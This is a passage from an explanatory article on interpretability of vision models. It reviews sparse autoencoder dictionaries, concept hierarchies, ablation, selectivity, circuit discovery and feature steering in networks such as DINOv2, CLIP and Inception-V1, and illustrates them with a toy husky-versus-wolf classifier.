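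The readings are halved because we read each feature separately. We could instead look for the smallest set of features, with no negative strengths, that adds up to the activations. For (0, 1), no single feature works, but fur and wheels, each at strength 1, fit exactly. This recovers both features at full strength, although it still can't recover all three at once.

### Learning a dictionary

That method requires knowing the directions, and in a real network nobody does. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the activations alone. It describes each vector of activations as

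*a* = *zD*

where *D* is a dictionary with one direction per row, and *z* lists how strongly each dictionary entry is present. For the photograph of fur and wheels, *z* is (1, 1, 0). In a trained autoencoder the equation holds only approximately. One part, the encoder, calculates *z* from *a*, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖*A* − *ZD*‖²

where each row of *A* is one vector of activations and each row of *Z* is its list of strengths. The strengths can't be negative, and at most *k* of them in each row can differ from zero. Without this limit, a large dictionary could rebuild the activations using entries that mean nothing. Nobody supplies labels. People name the entries afterwards, usually by looking at the images in which each is strongest.

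Fel and colleagues trained such a dictionary on DINOv2. Each vector has 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 32,000 entries. Using about eight entries per vector (*k* = 8), the autoencoder reproduced more than 88% of the variance in the activations. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn different entries in each training run, so the researchers required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. They approximated the set of possible averages with 128,000 cluster centres.

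Few people would have thought to probe for some of the entries. Three are active throughout the data set and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Hundreds of others respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lighting, and appear only in the registers, four extra vectors that don't belong to any patch.

The dictionary accounts for 88% of the variance, but it could still entirely miss a feature that matters a great deal to the output. Such a feature can account for little of the variance, as one did in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

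### What adds up to "rabbit"

DINOv2 has no class outputs, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on its activations. Its score for a class is *a* · *w*, where *w* is the class's list of weights. Replacing *a* with *zD* gives

score ≈ *z*₁(*d*₁ · *w*) + *z*₂(*d*₂ · *w*) + …

with one term for each entry. Each entry has a fixed weight for the class, *d* · *w*, which depends on how closely its direction matches the class's weights. In the two-unit example, suppose "dog" has weights of 2 and 1. Fur then has a weight of 2 × 0.87 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.24, wheels −1.24 and snow −1. A photograph of fur and snow scores 2.24 − 1 = 1.24, which is also what the activations give directly. To rank the entries for a class, the researchers multiplied each weight by the entry's average strength. The ranking describes what the added classifier relies on, which DINOv2 itself may use differently.

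Many of the top entries were objects or parts of objects. But for classes including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active across most of the picture except on the animal. It disappears when the researchers mask the animal, so it isn't simply a background detector. They interpret it as a kind of negation, roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here".

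Some of the evidence for "rabbit" is in patches of grass, which would not be the case if the category were a list of parts such as ears, fur and a tail. A vision transformer mixes information between patches, so a patch of grass can carry the information that a rabbit is nearby. A heatmap of the entry would highlight the grass, making the entry look just like a shortcut even though it depends on the rabbit.

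The negation is less certain, because the dictionary could produce the same pattern. Autoencoders are prone to absorption, in which a general entry fails to activate wherever more specific entries cover the same content. DINOv2 might represent "rabbit in this picture" in every patch, but the autoencoder can use only about eight entries per patch, and on the rabbit it might use them for ears and fur. The general entry would then activate only outside the rabbit. Checking whether activations on the rabbit still have a component in the general entry's direction would help to distinguish the two explanations.

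Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) found in *Beyond Semantics* that the position of a feature can be misleading in CLIP too. They cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared where each feature was active in the area the crops shared. Most features stayed in place, but a distinct group moved unpredictably. Further tests suggested that the stable features carry local detail and the unstable ones carry information about the whole image. A feature labeled "dog" might therefore track a patch of fur or the presence of a dog anywhere in the picture.

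### Directions or regions

Autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions. Fel and colleagues found that many directions in their dictionary form clusters of similar ones, and that some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, are almost exactly opposite, whereas on the usual account features are nearly at right angles. They also found that the patches of a single image form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after they removed information about position.

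They write their alternative, a sum of points from bounded regions, as

*x* = *z*₁*A*₁ + *z*₂*A*₂ + …

Each *A* is a group of landmark points called archetypes, and only a few groups contribute to any one vector. One group might contain rabbit, fox and cat, and another brown, white and grey. The strengths within a group can't be negative and must add up to 1. A patch could be 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 fox in the animal group, and entirely brown in the colour group. An archetype's strength therefore can't exceed 1, whereas the strength of a direction has no upper limit.

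Part of the argument is mathematical. An attention head, the component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with weights that add up to 1. Its output therefore lies inside the region that those vectors enclose. A layer adds the outputs of several heads, so the result is a sum of points, one from each head's region. The proof is correct, but the vectors at the corners of each region change with the image. It doesn't show that any corner stays fixed from one image to the next and represents "rabbit".

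Fel and colleagues call their results "compatible evidence, not proof". A straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the area where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. Ten archetypes per image reproduced the activations about as well as the sparse autoencoder did, but fitting archetypes to one image is easier than finding a dictionary that works for all of them. The clusters in the dictionary may partly result from how the researchers built it, since averages of real activations will share whatever real activations have in common.

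They also cite research by Park and colleagues on language models, in which categories take the form of polytopes, shapes with flat sides and corners. "Animal", for example, might be a shape with kinds of animal at its corners. The geometric relations between these shapes mirror the relations between the words' meanings, including which categories contain which others. This supports the view that categories are regions, but the corners are also vectors, so the finding extends the directions account as much as it contradicts it. It also may not carry over to image networks, because text often includes explicit statements that a dog is an animal, while DINOv2 was trained only on pictures.

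### Agreement with human labels

Features can explain a category only if someone can tell what they track. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with labels that people had given to photographs. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and 80 kinds of everyday object. The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 entries on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. They then matched each label with the feature, or set of up to three features, that was active on the photographs most closely matching those with the label.

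The researchers measured the match with the F₁ score, which combines two proportions. Suppose a feature is active on 40 photographs, 50 photographs show a striped breast, and 30 are in both groups. Then 75% of the photographs that activate the feature show a striped breast, the feature is active on 60% of the photographs that show one, and F₁ is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. Larger dictionaries score higher by chance alone, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

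For every type of autoencoder, sets of features matched the labels better than single features did, which suggests that the autoencoders often split one human concept into several features. Even the sets scored well below linear probes trained on the same labels, so the activations contained more information about the attributes than the features captured.

A feature could also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the attribute. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one picture lacks an object. The matched features should switch on or off with the edit. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with labels kept improving as the dictionary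 grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. One feature in a large dictionary matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly were all of tennis, and one showed no ball.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but that may apply only to small data sets like theirs. With the bird photographs, two types of autoencoder reconstructed new activations less accurately as the dictionary grew, a sign of overfitting. A dictionary trained on over a million images may behave differently. The features were also imperfectly selective. Edits to the bird pictures should not have affected the features, or sets of features, matched to unedited attributes, but about one in five of these switched on or off.

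### Groups and hierarchies

The bird attributes are mostly smaller than a category. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that correspond to groups of categories. They trained an autoencoder on each of the 40 layers of a large version of DINOv2. For each feature, they took the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet group containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's classes that activate it. A feature active for every kind of whale and nothing else would have a coverage of 1.

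| | Number examined | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Autoencoder features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

The autoencoders did far better than chance, but only about one feature in a thousand passed. In layer 36, 90 features fully covered groups of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. This is the most informative result, because a feature active for a single class automatically has a coverage of 1. DINOv2 must have picked up these groups from the photographs, since neither it nor the autoencoders learned from labels.

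If features form a hierarchy, a feature for whales should be active whenever a feature for one kind of whale is. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* for six types of autoencoder on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. They built the links from 500,000 images and evaluated them on another 500,000.

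Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. One type of autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the activations with several limits on the number of active entries, produced deeper ones. Its feature for birds led to one for chickens, and that led to roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also led to angels, probably because of their wings. In CLIP, a feature for "pool" led to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which have little in common except the word. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, so some of its visual categories seem to follow the language.

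Absorption was a problem for every type of autoencoder. Even when the general and specific features were both active, the general one often responded more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly. Grandien and colleagues included one autoencoder because its design imposes a hierarchy, but it did no better. Its general and specific features were active together, as designed, yet the supposedly specific features didn't have more specific meanings than the general ones.

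Grandien and colleagues judged how specific a feature is by scoring how similar its images are to one another. Klotz and colleagues found that the average of this score barely distinguishes trained autoencoders from untrained ones. But Grandien and colleagues also checked their measures against ImageNet's known hierarchy, so the comparison between general and specific features may still hold.

### Do the same features come back?

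If retraining an autoencoder on the same activations produced a different dictionary, it would be hard to say which dictionary described the network. Grandien and colleagues trained their autoencoders from three random starting points. On CLIP, the standard type placed 2,120 features in its hierarchy (standard deviation 42) and formed 225 groups (standard deviation 16). They conclude that the structure isn't sensitive to the training run.

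By these numbers, the hierarchies were similar in size, but they may have contained different features. One run might have a feature for birds where another has separate features for feathers and beaks, and the totals could still agree. To find out, we would have to compare the features one by one. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) used a suitable method in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* to follow features through a vision transformer's training. It treats two features as similar if the same images rank highly on both. Applying it to repeated runs of an autoencoder on one finished network would show how many features recur. Because autoencoder features can differ between runs, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues treat them only as candidates.

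### Testing the linear hypothesis

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether autoencoders that meet the hypothesis's technical conditions also produce features people can understand. They trained three types of autoencoder on three networks and three sets of photographs, 27 combinations in all. To score a feature, they divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model describe each square. A language model then read the descriptions for five images, along with the feature's activation in each square, and guessed what the feature responds to. It used that guess to predict the activations for ten other images. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and they averaged these scores over features.

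| Type of autoencoder | Share of entries active | Variance reproduced | Correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Keeps only the strongest entries | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Adds entries one at a time | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Every combination reproduced the activations well, but the explanations predicted them poorly. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand the features. For comparison, autoencoders on language models have scored about 0.15 on a similar test. Different measures of interpretability also ranked the dictionaries differently.

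A small survey gives the score some support. Sixteen people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and their scores over 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. With so few images, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Scores may also be low because the written descriptions leave out much of what is in a picture.

The experiment is weaker as a test of the linear hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, few entries should be active at once and the directions should be nearly perpendicular, but Chiaburu and colleagues point out that their sparser dictionaries contained more similar directions. However, half the entries in the basic dictionaries were active at once, so those dictionaries were hardly sparse. Their measure of similarity between directions was also the same to four decimal places for all three sets of photographs, and even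 for two different networks. This suggests that it reflected the dictionaries' random starting values, not anything they learned. An autoencoder can also fail to find the right directions even if they exist.

### Why expect a "wet nose"?

These evaluations mostly measure how well features match human concepts. In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, Hill argues that there was never any reason to expect a match. People might list a wet nose, ears and fur as the marks of a dog, but a system that isn't human need not use them. People may not use them either, since we might recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of their heads without being able to say so. Hill compares the search for units that match human concepts to expecting a network to contain the four humours, the bodily fluids once used to explain human personality. In her view, we already know exactly how a network works because we can inspect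 all its weights and connections, and it only seems mysterious when we try to force it into familiar concepts.

The rotation experiment answers part of this. If human concepts had no special place in AlexNet, mixing its units at random would not have removed 80% of the matches. Hill herself gives a plausible reason for the match when she says it is no surprise that networks trained on text reproduce the structure people put into their data. People chose ImageNet's categories and took its photographs, so image networks also learn from data with some human structure.

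Her argument is stronger against methods that begin with a list of human concepts, because they can find only what is on the list. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list, and can find features nobody would have put on one, such as "Elsewhere" features. Knowing all of a classifier's weights also isn't enough to answer the questions people ask about it. Someone could have every weight of a network that labels huskies as wolves and still not know that snow causes the error.

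### Short accounts and unusual cases

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave too much out. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, and the essay argues that such large models would be unnecessary if a paragraph could capture what they do. Much of the complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases where mistakes are dangerous. The essay also notes that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

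One reply is that a dictionary is a long account of the network, and only the description of each patch is short. The DINOv2 dictionary contains about 25 million numbers. Different patches can use different entries, so an unusual case can have its own entry. In practice it may not get one, because an autoencoder is trained to reduce the total error, and an entry for something rare usually reduces that error very little. Klotz and colleagues found no usable feature for purple underparts, which few of their birds had. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed purple underparts.

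Olson and colleagues found that the damage is uneven. They trained one linear classifier on DINOv2's activations and another on autoencoder features computed from those activations, both using ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier trained on features was slightly more accurate on new photographs (83.8% against 83.2%) and also more accurate on photographs chosen because networks often misclassify them (61.8% against 58.2%). But it was less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes (66.3% against 75.2%). The features therefore kept the information needed to classify some unusual images but lost it for others, and accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reveal this loss.

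The essay's approach still allows for features, since it recommends studying patterns of activity across many units, and a dictionary entry is one such pattern. It objects mainly to the hope of a complete account that people can read. A partial account can still be useful if researchers know where it fails. For a classifier, they can find out by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, running the rest of the network, and seeing which images get a different label.

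## Changing the network to test what it uses

Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the network's labels less accurate. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, did this at the last layer of a version of CLIP, with a separate autoencoder for each set of photographs. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and from 51.8% to 48.1% on 200 species of birds. It fell most on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 56.6% to 36.3%. The reconstructions had evidently lost some of the information that CLIP uses to label photographs.

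A probe couldn't have shown this, since a network may not use the information a probe can read. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives an example from a vision transformer. The class became easier to read from the activations in later layers, but the most active features there often didn't drive the network towards the class, and could even work against it.

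### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation removes part of a network, usually by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average over many images. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same part of the network produced for a different image. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations or subtracts it, and researchers can vary the amount.

These methods can give different answers about the toy classifier's husky, whose logits are 7.7 for wolf and 7 for dog. Setting the snow activation to 0 corrects the label. If the average snow activation over many photographs is 0.4, setting the husky's activation to that average lowers the wolf logit only to 7.1, so the label stays "wolf". Patching in the snow activation from a picture of the husky on grass corrects the label, but using one from another snowy picture may change nothing. Steering shows how much snow matters,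 because the label changes once we subtract more than 0.7 from the snow activation. All these results are correct, so "we ablated snow" doesn't mean much unless we also know what replaced the original activation.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing a unit's output with its average damaged their networks more than replacing it with 0. This may be because many units output 0 for most images, so later layers rarely receive the average from them.

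Changing one unit can also produce a combination of activations that no photograph would. In the mixed version of the toy classifier, the husky's two mixed units have activations of 2.5 and 3.5. Setting the second to 0 doubles the dog logit to 14, but a photograph would need a muzzle activation of 5 and a snow activation of −2.5 to produce that combination. Patching in the second unit's activation from the husky on grass, 1.5, is less extreme but still implies a snow activation of −1. We have to patch both units together to get the logits of the real picture on grass.

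### Removing units that prefer one class

To test the idea of one dedicated unit per category, Morcos and colleagues first scored each unit with a selectivity index:

(average activation for the unit's best class − average for all other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit's selectivity is 1 if it is active for only one class and 0 if it is equally active for every class. When units were ablated one at a time in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. For handwritten digits the correlation was close to zero, and in an ImageNet network the selective units were no more important than the others.

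*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When a unit that responded to beds was removed from a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in its worst-affected class.

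Looking only at the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since any change to a network will alter some borderline predictions. But the affected classes were usually related to what the removed unit responded to. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on fountains, hot springs and waterfalls, with a 50-point drop for waterfalls.

These units matter, but they aren't dedicated to one class. The bed unit helps with several kinds of room, and the network can still recognise many bedrooms without it. On average, removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Other networks can still work after losing far more of their units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) describes a classifier that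 still gave Birman cats a probability of 0.83 after 70% of its channels were removed at random. When the channels that focused most on the tail were removed first, the probability was 0.61.

Ablation has a further limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. It removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on having it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. If several units do the same job, removing one may also have no effect. They therefore changed the training, which minimised

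classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, discouraging selective units lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. When average selectivity was lowered further, to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% at the strongest setting.

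The network's selectivity might have shifted from single units to linear combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers. Some class-selective combinations have to remain near the end because the last layer must produce a separate score for each class.

The index measures preference for a single class, so this experiment isn't evidence against units that detect features such as fur. A unit that responded equally to half of the classes and never to the rest would score about 0.33, close to the ordinary network's average. Most of that network's units were probably never close to responding to only one class.

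Leavitt and Morcos (2020), working at Facebook AI, asked whether a network needs selectivity or only produces it as a by-product. Their experiment shows that a network can work with much less selectivity, but it does not show that ordinary networks do not use the selective units they have. Removing the bed unit did harm, so that unit was not just a by-product.

### A car made of windows and wheels

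If a category doesn't have its own unit throughout the network, the network might assemble it from units for parts. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about Inception-V1, gives the best-known example. A unit in one of the middle layers responds to cars, and its main inputs come from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position. Windows increase the car unit's activation in the upper part of its patch and decrease it in the lower part, and wheels do the opposite.

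Suppose each of these weights is 1 or −1. A car the right way up, with windows above and wheels below, contributes 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car contributes −1 − 1 = −2, which the unit turns into 0. The unit therefore responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence. The network's final label may not depend on the arrangement, since wheels could also affect the label through other units. In the next layer, the network has no equally clear car unit and spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to other things.

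Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, writes that researchers doing this kind of work first have to understand the units correctly, and then the weights between them. If the "wheel" unit responded to any dark circle, the weights would be the same but the explanation of the car unit would be wrong. The evidence for the car circuit comes mainly from the weights and images that excite the units.

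*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a much more thorough test of a simpler circuit in the same network, which detects curves. Researchers set the weights of a second network by hand, following their account of how the original detects curves. They then showed both networks synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations, and the responses were similar. The car circuit has not had a test like this. A first step would be to silence the wheel unit and measure how much this lowers the car unit's activation and the logits for types of car.

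### Tracing the circuit for one class

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) automatically searches vision transformers for circuits, starting from a class. A circuit here is a set of connections between the network's components, which are its attention heads and the blocks that process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so researchers can change what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere.

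For each class, they take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. A program cuts out the object in each photograph and fills the gap with plausible background, so a picture of a zebra becomes a picture of the same grassland without a zebra. They run the network on both versions and record what each component sends. The input to component *v* is then

Σ [*i* × (*u*'s output for the original) + (1 − *i*) × (*u*'s output for the edited picture)]

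summed over all earlier components *u*, where *i* is 1 if the connection from *u* to *v* is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't.

At the start, every connection is in the circuit. The program replaces one connection's value for the original photograph with its value for the edited picture, then measures how much the class's logit changes. If the change is below a threshold, the connection keeps the edited value and is left out of the circuit. Otherwise, the program restores the original value and keeps the connection in the circuit. It then tests the next connection. After the search, the researchers check how often the network gives the right label when only the remaining connections carry information from the original photographs. They call a circuit faithful if its performance is close to the full network's.

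In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had nearly perfect accuracy. These circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from the best competing method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients instead of testing it.

The check uses only photographs of the chosen class, so a circuit that labelled everything "zebra" would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this weakness by combining the circuits for two classes, and report that the combined circuits can tell the two classes apart without further training.

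The edited pictures also keep their backgrounds, so the method can miss a shortcut that relies on the background. Suppose we apply it to the toy classifier, using a picture of a wolf in snow that produces the same activations as the husky picture. Cutting out the wolf changes the activations from (2, 1.5, 1) to (0, 0, 1). Patching the fur connection lowers the wolf logit by 4 and patching the muzzle connection lowers it by 2.7, so both stay in the circuit. Patching the snow connection changes nothing, because the snow activation is 1 in both pictures, so the method removes that connection from the circuit. The remaining circuit is perfectly accurate, because the snow still adds 1 to the wolf logit from outside the circuit. Without that 1, the classifier would label the picture "dog".

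Żukowska and colleagues deliberately keep the background so that the circuits reflect the object. That is reasonable for studying how the network processes zebras. But the circuit for "wolf" would detect fur and muzzle, while the explanation for the husky's label would be the snow in the image. We need both the circuit and the explanation to know what the classifier does.

### Many circuits for one class

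Similar classes have similar circuits. Żukowska and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped far more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for rifles. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same pattern for individual units in a different vision transformer.

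Two classes can share a connection without sharing a feature, because each connection carries a long vector for every patch, and that vector can hold different information for each class. When Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits that distinguish one class from another, most of the connections they found were already in the circuits for both classes. The difference between the classes may therefore lie in what the connections carry, which the circuit doesn't specify.

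The method also finds different circuits for the same class when it is run on different samples of photographs. Across 20 runs per class, the overlap between runs was typically 0.6 to 0.8, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 75 to 89. Only 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. Connections that started from attention heads varied the most.

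Some of this variation comes from the sampling, since circuits became more consistent as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128. But Żukowska and colleagues think the network also has several ways of doing the same job. Suppose two attention heads both signal fur, and either signal is enough. The program can remove whichever head it tests first without harm, but must then keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing. Either circuit would be faithful, but it would leave out one of the two heads the network uses to signal fur.

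Changing the rule for selecting a circuit may not settle which circuit is right. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from autoencoder features, and three different selection rules gave circuits that were about equally faithful. The skull images showed that two networks can do the same thing in different ways, and a single network may also contain several ways of doing it. Reporting a set of circuits, and how often each connection appears in them, would therefore be more informative than reporting only one.

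Patching can also create unnatural combinations here. Each output comes from a realistic picture, but a component may receive evidence of a zebra's stripes from one head and evidence of empty grassland from another. Its response to that mixture might differ from its response to ordinary photographs. Replacing the zebra with plausible background makes this less likely than covering it with a grey square, but doesn't rule it out.

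A circuit can also be faithful without being easy to understand. The simplified graph of a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has about 2,000 connections, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200. Knowing which 200 connections are enough for the category "zebra" helps, but researchers still have to find out what information each one carries.

### Starting from one image

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, work in the other direction, starting with one image and the units whose activation for it is in the top 1% compared with other images. From each unit, they follow the connections forward. They link a unit to one in the next layer if silencing the first greatly reduces the second's activation and if many of the same images strongly activate both. For a photograph of a scoreboard, this gave 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

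These circuits can include the background, which the class circuits leave out by design. They are also easier to interpret, because the second condition favours units that respond to similar things. But the condition could remove a real connection between units that respond to different things, such as wheels and cars.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting all their units to 0. In ResNet-50, the average logit over 100 images fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 15.7, and silencing units outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. This comparison favours the circuits, because their starting units were chosen for being very active, and silencing an active unit has a larger effect than silencing a less active one. A control group of equally active units would be fairer.

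They also used the circuits to examine why ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They silenced or doubled the units in each circuit and recorded the schipperke logit. The logit rose most when they silenced a circuit whose units responded to images of soccer balls or doubled one whose units matched schipperkes. The researchers explained the error with an account of the units they already had, instead of guessing at the representation from the error. However, they tested only one photograph, and a higher schipperke logit corrects the label only if it exceeds the soccer ball logit.

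### Using features to correct labels

Chatzoudis and colleagues corrected many more errors by steering CLIP, using a method that needs no labels. They run an image through the network and use an autoencoder to find the image's active features. They then strengthen these features by the same factor, calculate how that would change the network's activations, and add the change to the original activations. Some of the largest improvements on CIFAR-100 were for classes that CLIP often confused with similar ones.

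| Class | Common wrong label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | lawn mower | 55% | 80% |
| Forest | pine tree | 35% | 58% |
| Man | boy | 53% | 74% |
| Snake | worm | 61% | 76% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.5%, so most classes gained much less than these. Some of the gains may also have come at the expense of similar classes. For example, a change that makes CLIP more likely to answer "man" will correct the labels of some men but could mislabel some boys.

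The steering clearly repairs errors, but it's less clear that the features explain them. If *x* is the image's vector of activations and *b* is roughly the average over the training images, Chatzoudis and colleagues show that the method produces

*x* + α(*x* − *b*) + α × (the autoencoder's reconstruction error)

before rescaling, where α sets the strength. With a perfect autoencoder, the last term would vanish and the formula would no longer depend on the features at all. The method would simply exaggerate whatever makes an image different from the average. Doing that without an autoencoder would show how much the features contribute.

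Choosing which features to strengthen helps much more. When the researchers made this choice using the true labels of similar training photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached 81.95%. Steering with the same labels but without the autoencoder reached 81.85%, and on Tiny ImageNet it did better than steering with the autoencoder (80.4% against 73.3%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most useful for rebuilding activations are often not the ones most useful for classification.

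Żukowska and colleagues steered CLIP along the connections in a circuit, which greatly reduced errors caused by misleading text in images. Steering along random connections worked much less well, so in this case the improvement depended on the circuit itself.

Even a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a good repair. Removing the snow feature from the toy classifier corrects the label of every husky in the snow, but it also makes the classifier label every wolf a dog. Snow was the only feature that favoured "wolf" over "dog", so fixing this classifier would require training it to use another feature that distinguishes wolves from dogs.

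### Why look for a mechanism?

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for mechanisms even though this takes a lot of time and resources. They describe most work on explaining AI as "divide-and-conquer", in which researchers choose a method such as LIME to answer a particular question about a particular decision. They accept that this often works, but object that the answers, even taken together, don't explain how the whole system works, much as recordings of the brain's electrical activity don't reveal its anatomy.

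A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce its behaviour. Kästner and Crook borrow this idea and its methods from biology. Researchers break a task into smaller ones, find the parts that carry them out, and try to put the system back together. The results should let researchers predict what the system will do in untested situations.

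The toy classifier supports their argument. The explanation of the husky's label was not enough to predict how the classifier would label a table in the snow, but anyone who knows the weights and what the three units respond to can predict that it would mislabel the table.

Kästner and Crook's main example from a real network is the curve circuit, which involves about 50,000 weights over five layers. Its discoverers considered a rival explanation, that the units detected particular curved objects, and ruled it out using synthetic curves with different colours and fillings. Rebuilding the circuit by hand was a harder test, because a wrong account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

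Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can study large networks this way despite their complexity, because patterns recur and not every weight needs separate study. Inception-V1, for example, has families of units that detect the same shape at different angles. They add that researchers can inspect every weight in a network and run any experiment they like on it, which biologists can't do with a brain. They think the only way to find out whether a given network divides into understandable parts is to try.

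This is a good reason to try, but curves are an unusually easy case. Researchers can draw a curve at any angle and know how a curve detector should respond. They can't vary a dog so precisely, and there is no agreed list of what a dog detector should respond to. The car circuit is closer to a category but less well tested. The class circuits are faithful but don't show what information their connections carry, so someone with the circuit for "zebra" couldn't predict whether the network would recognise a zebra without stripes.
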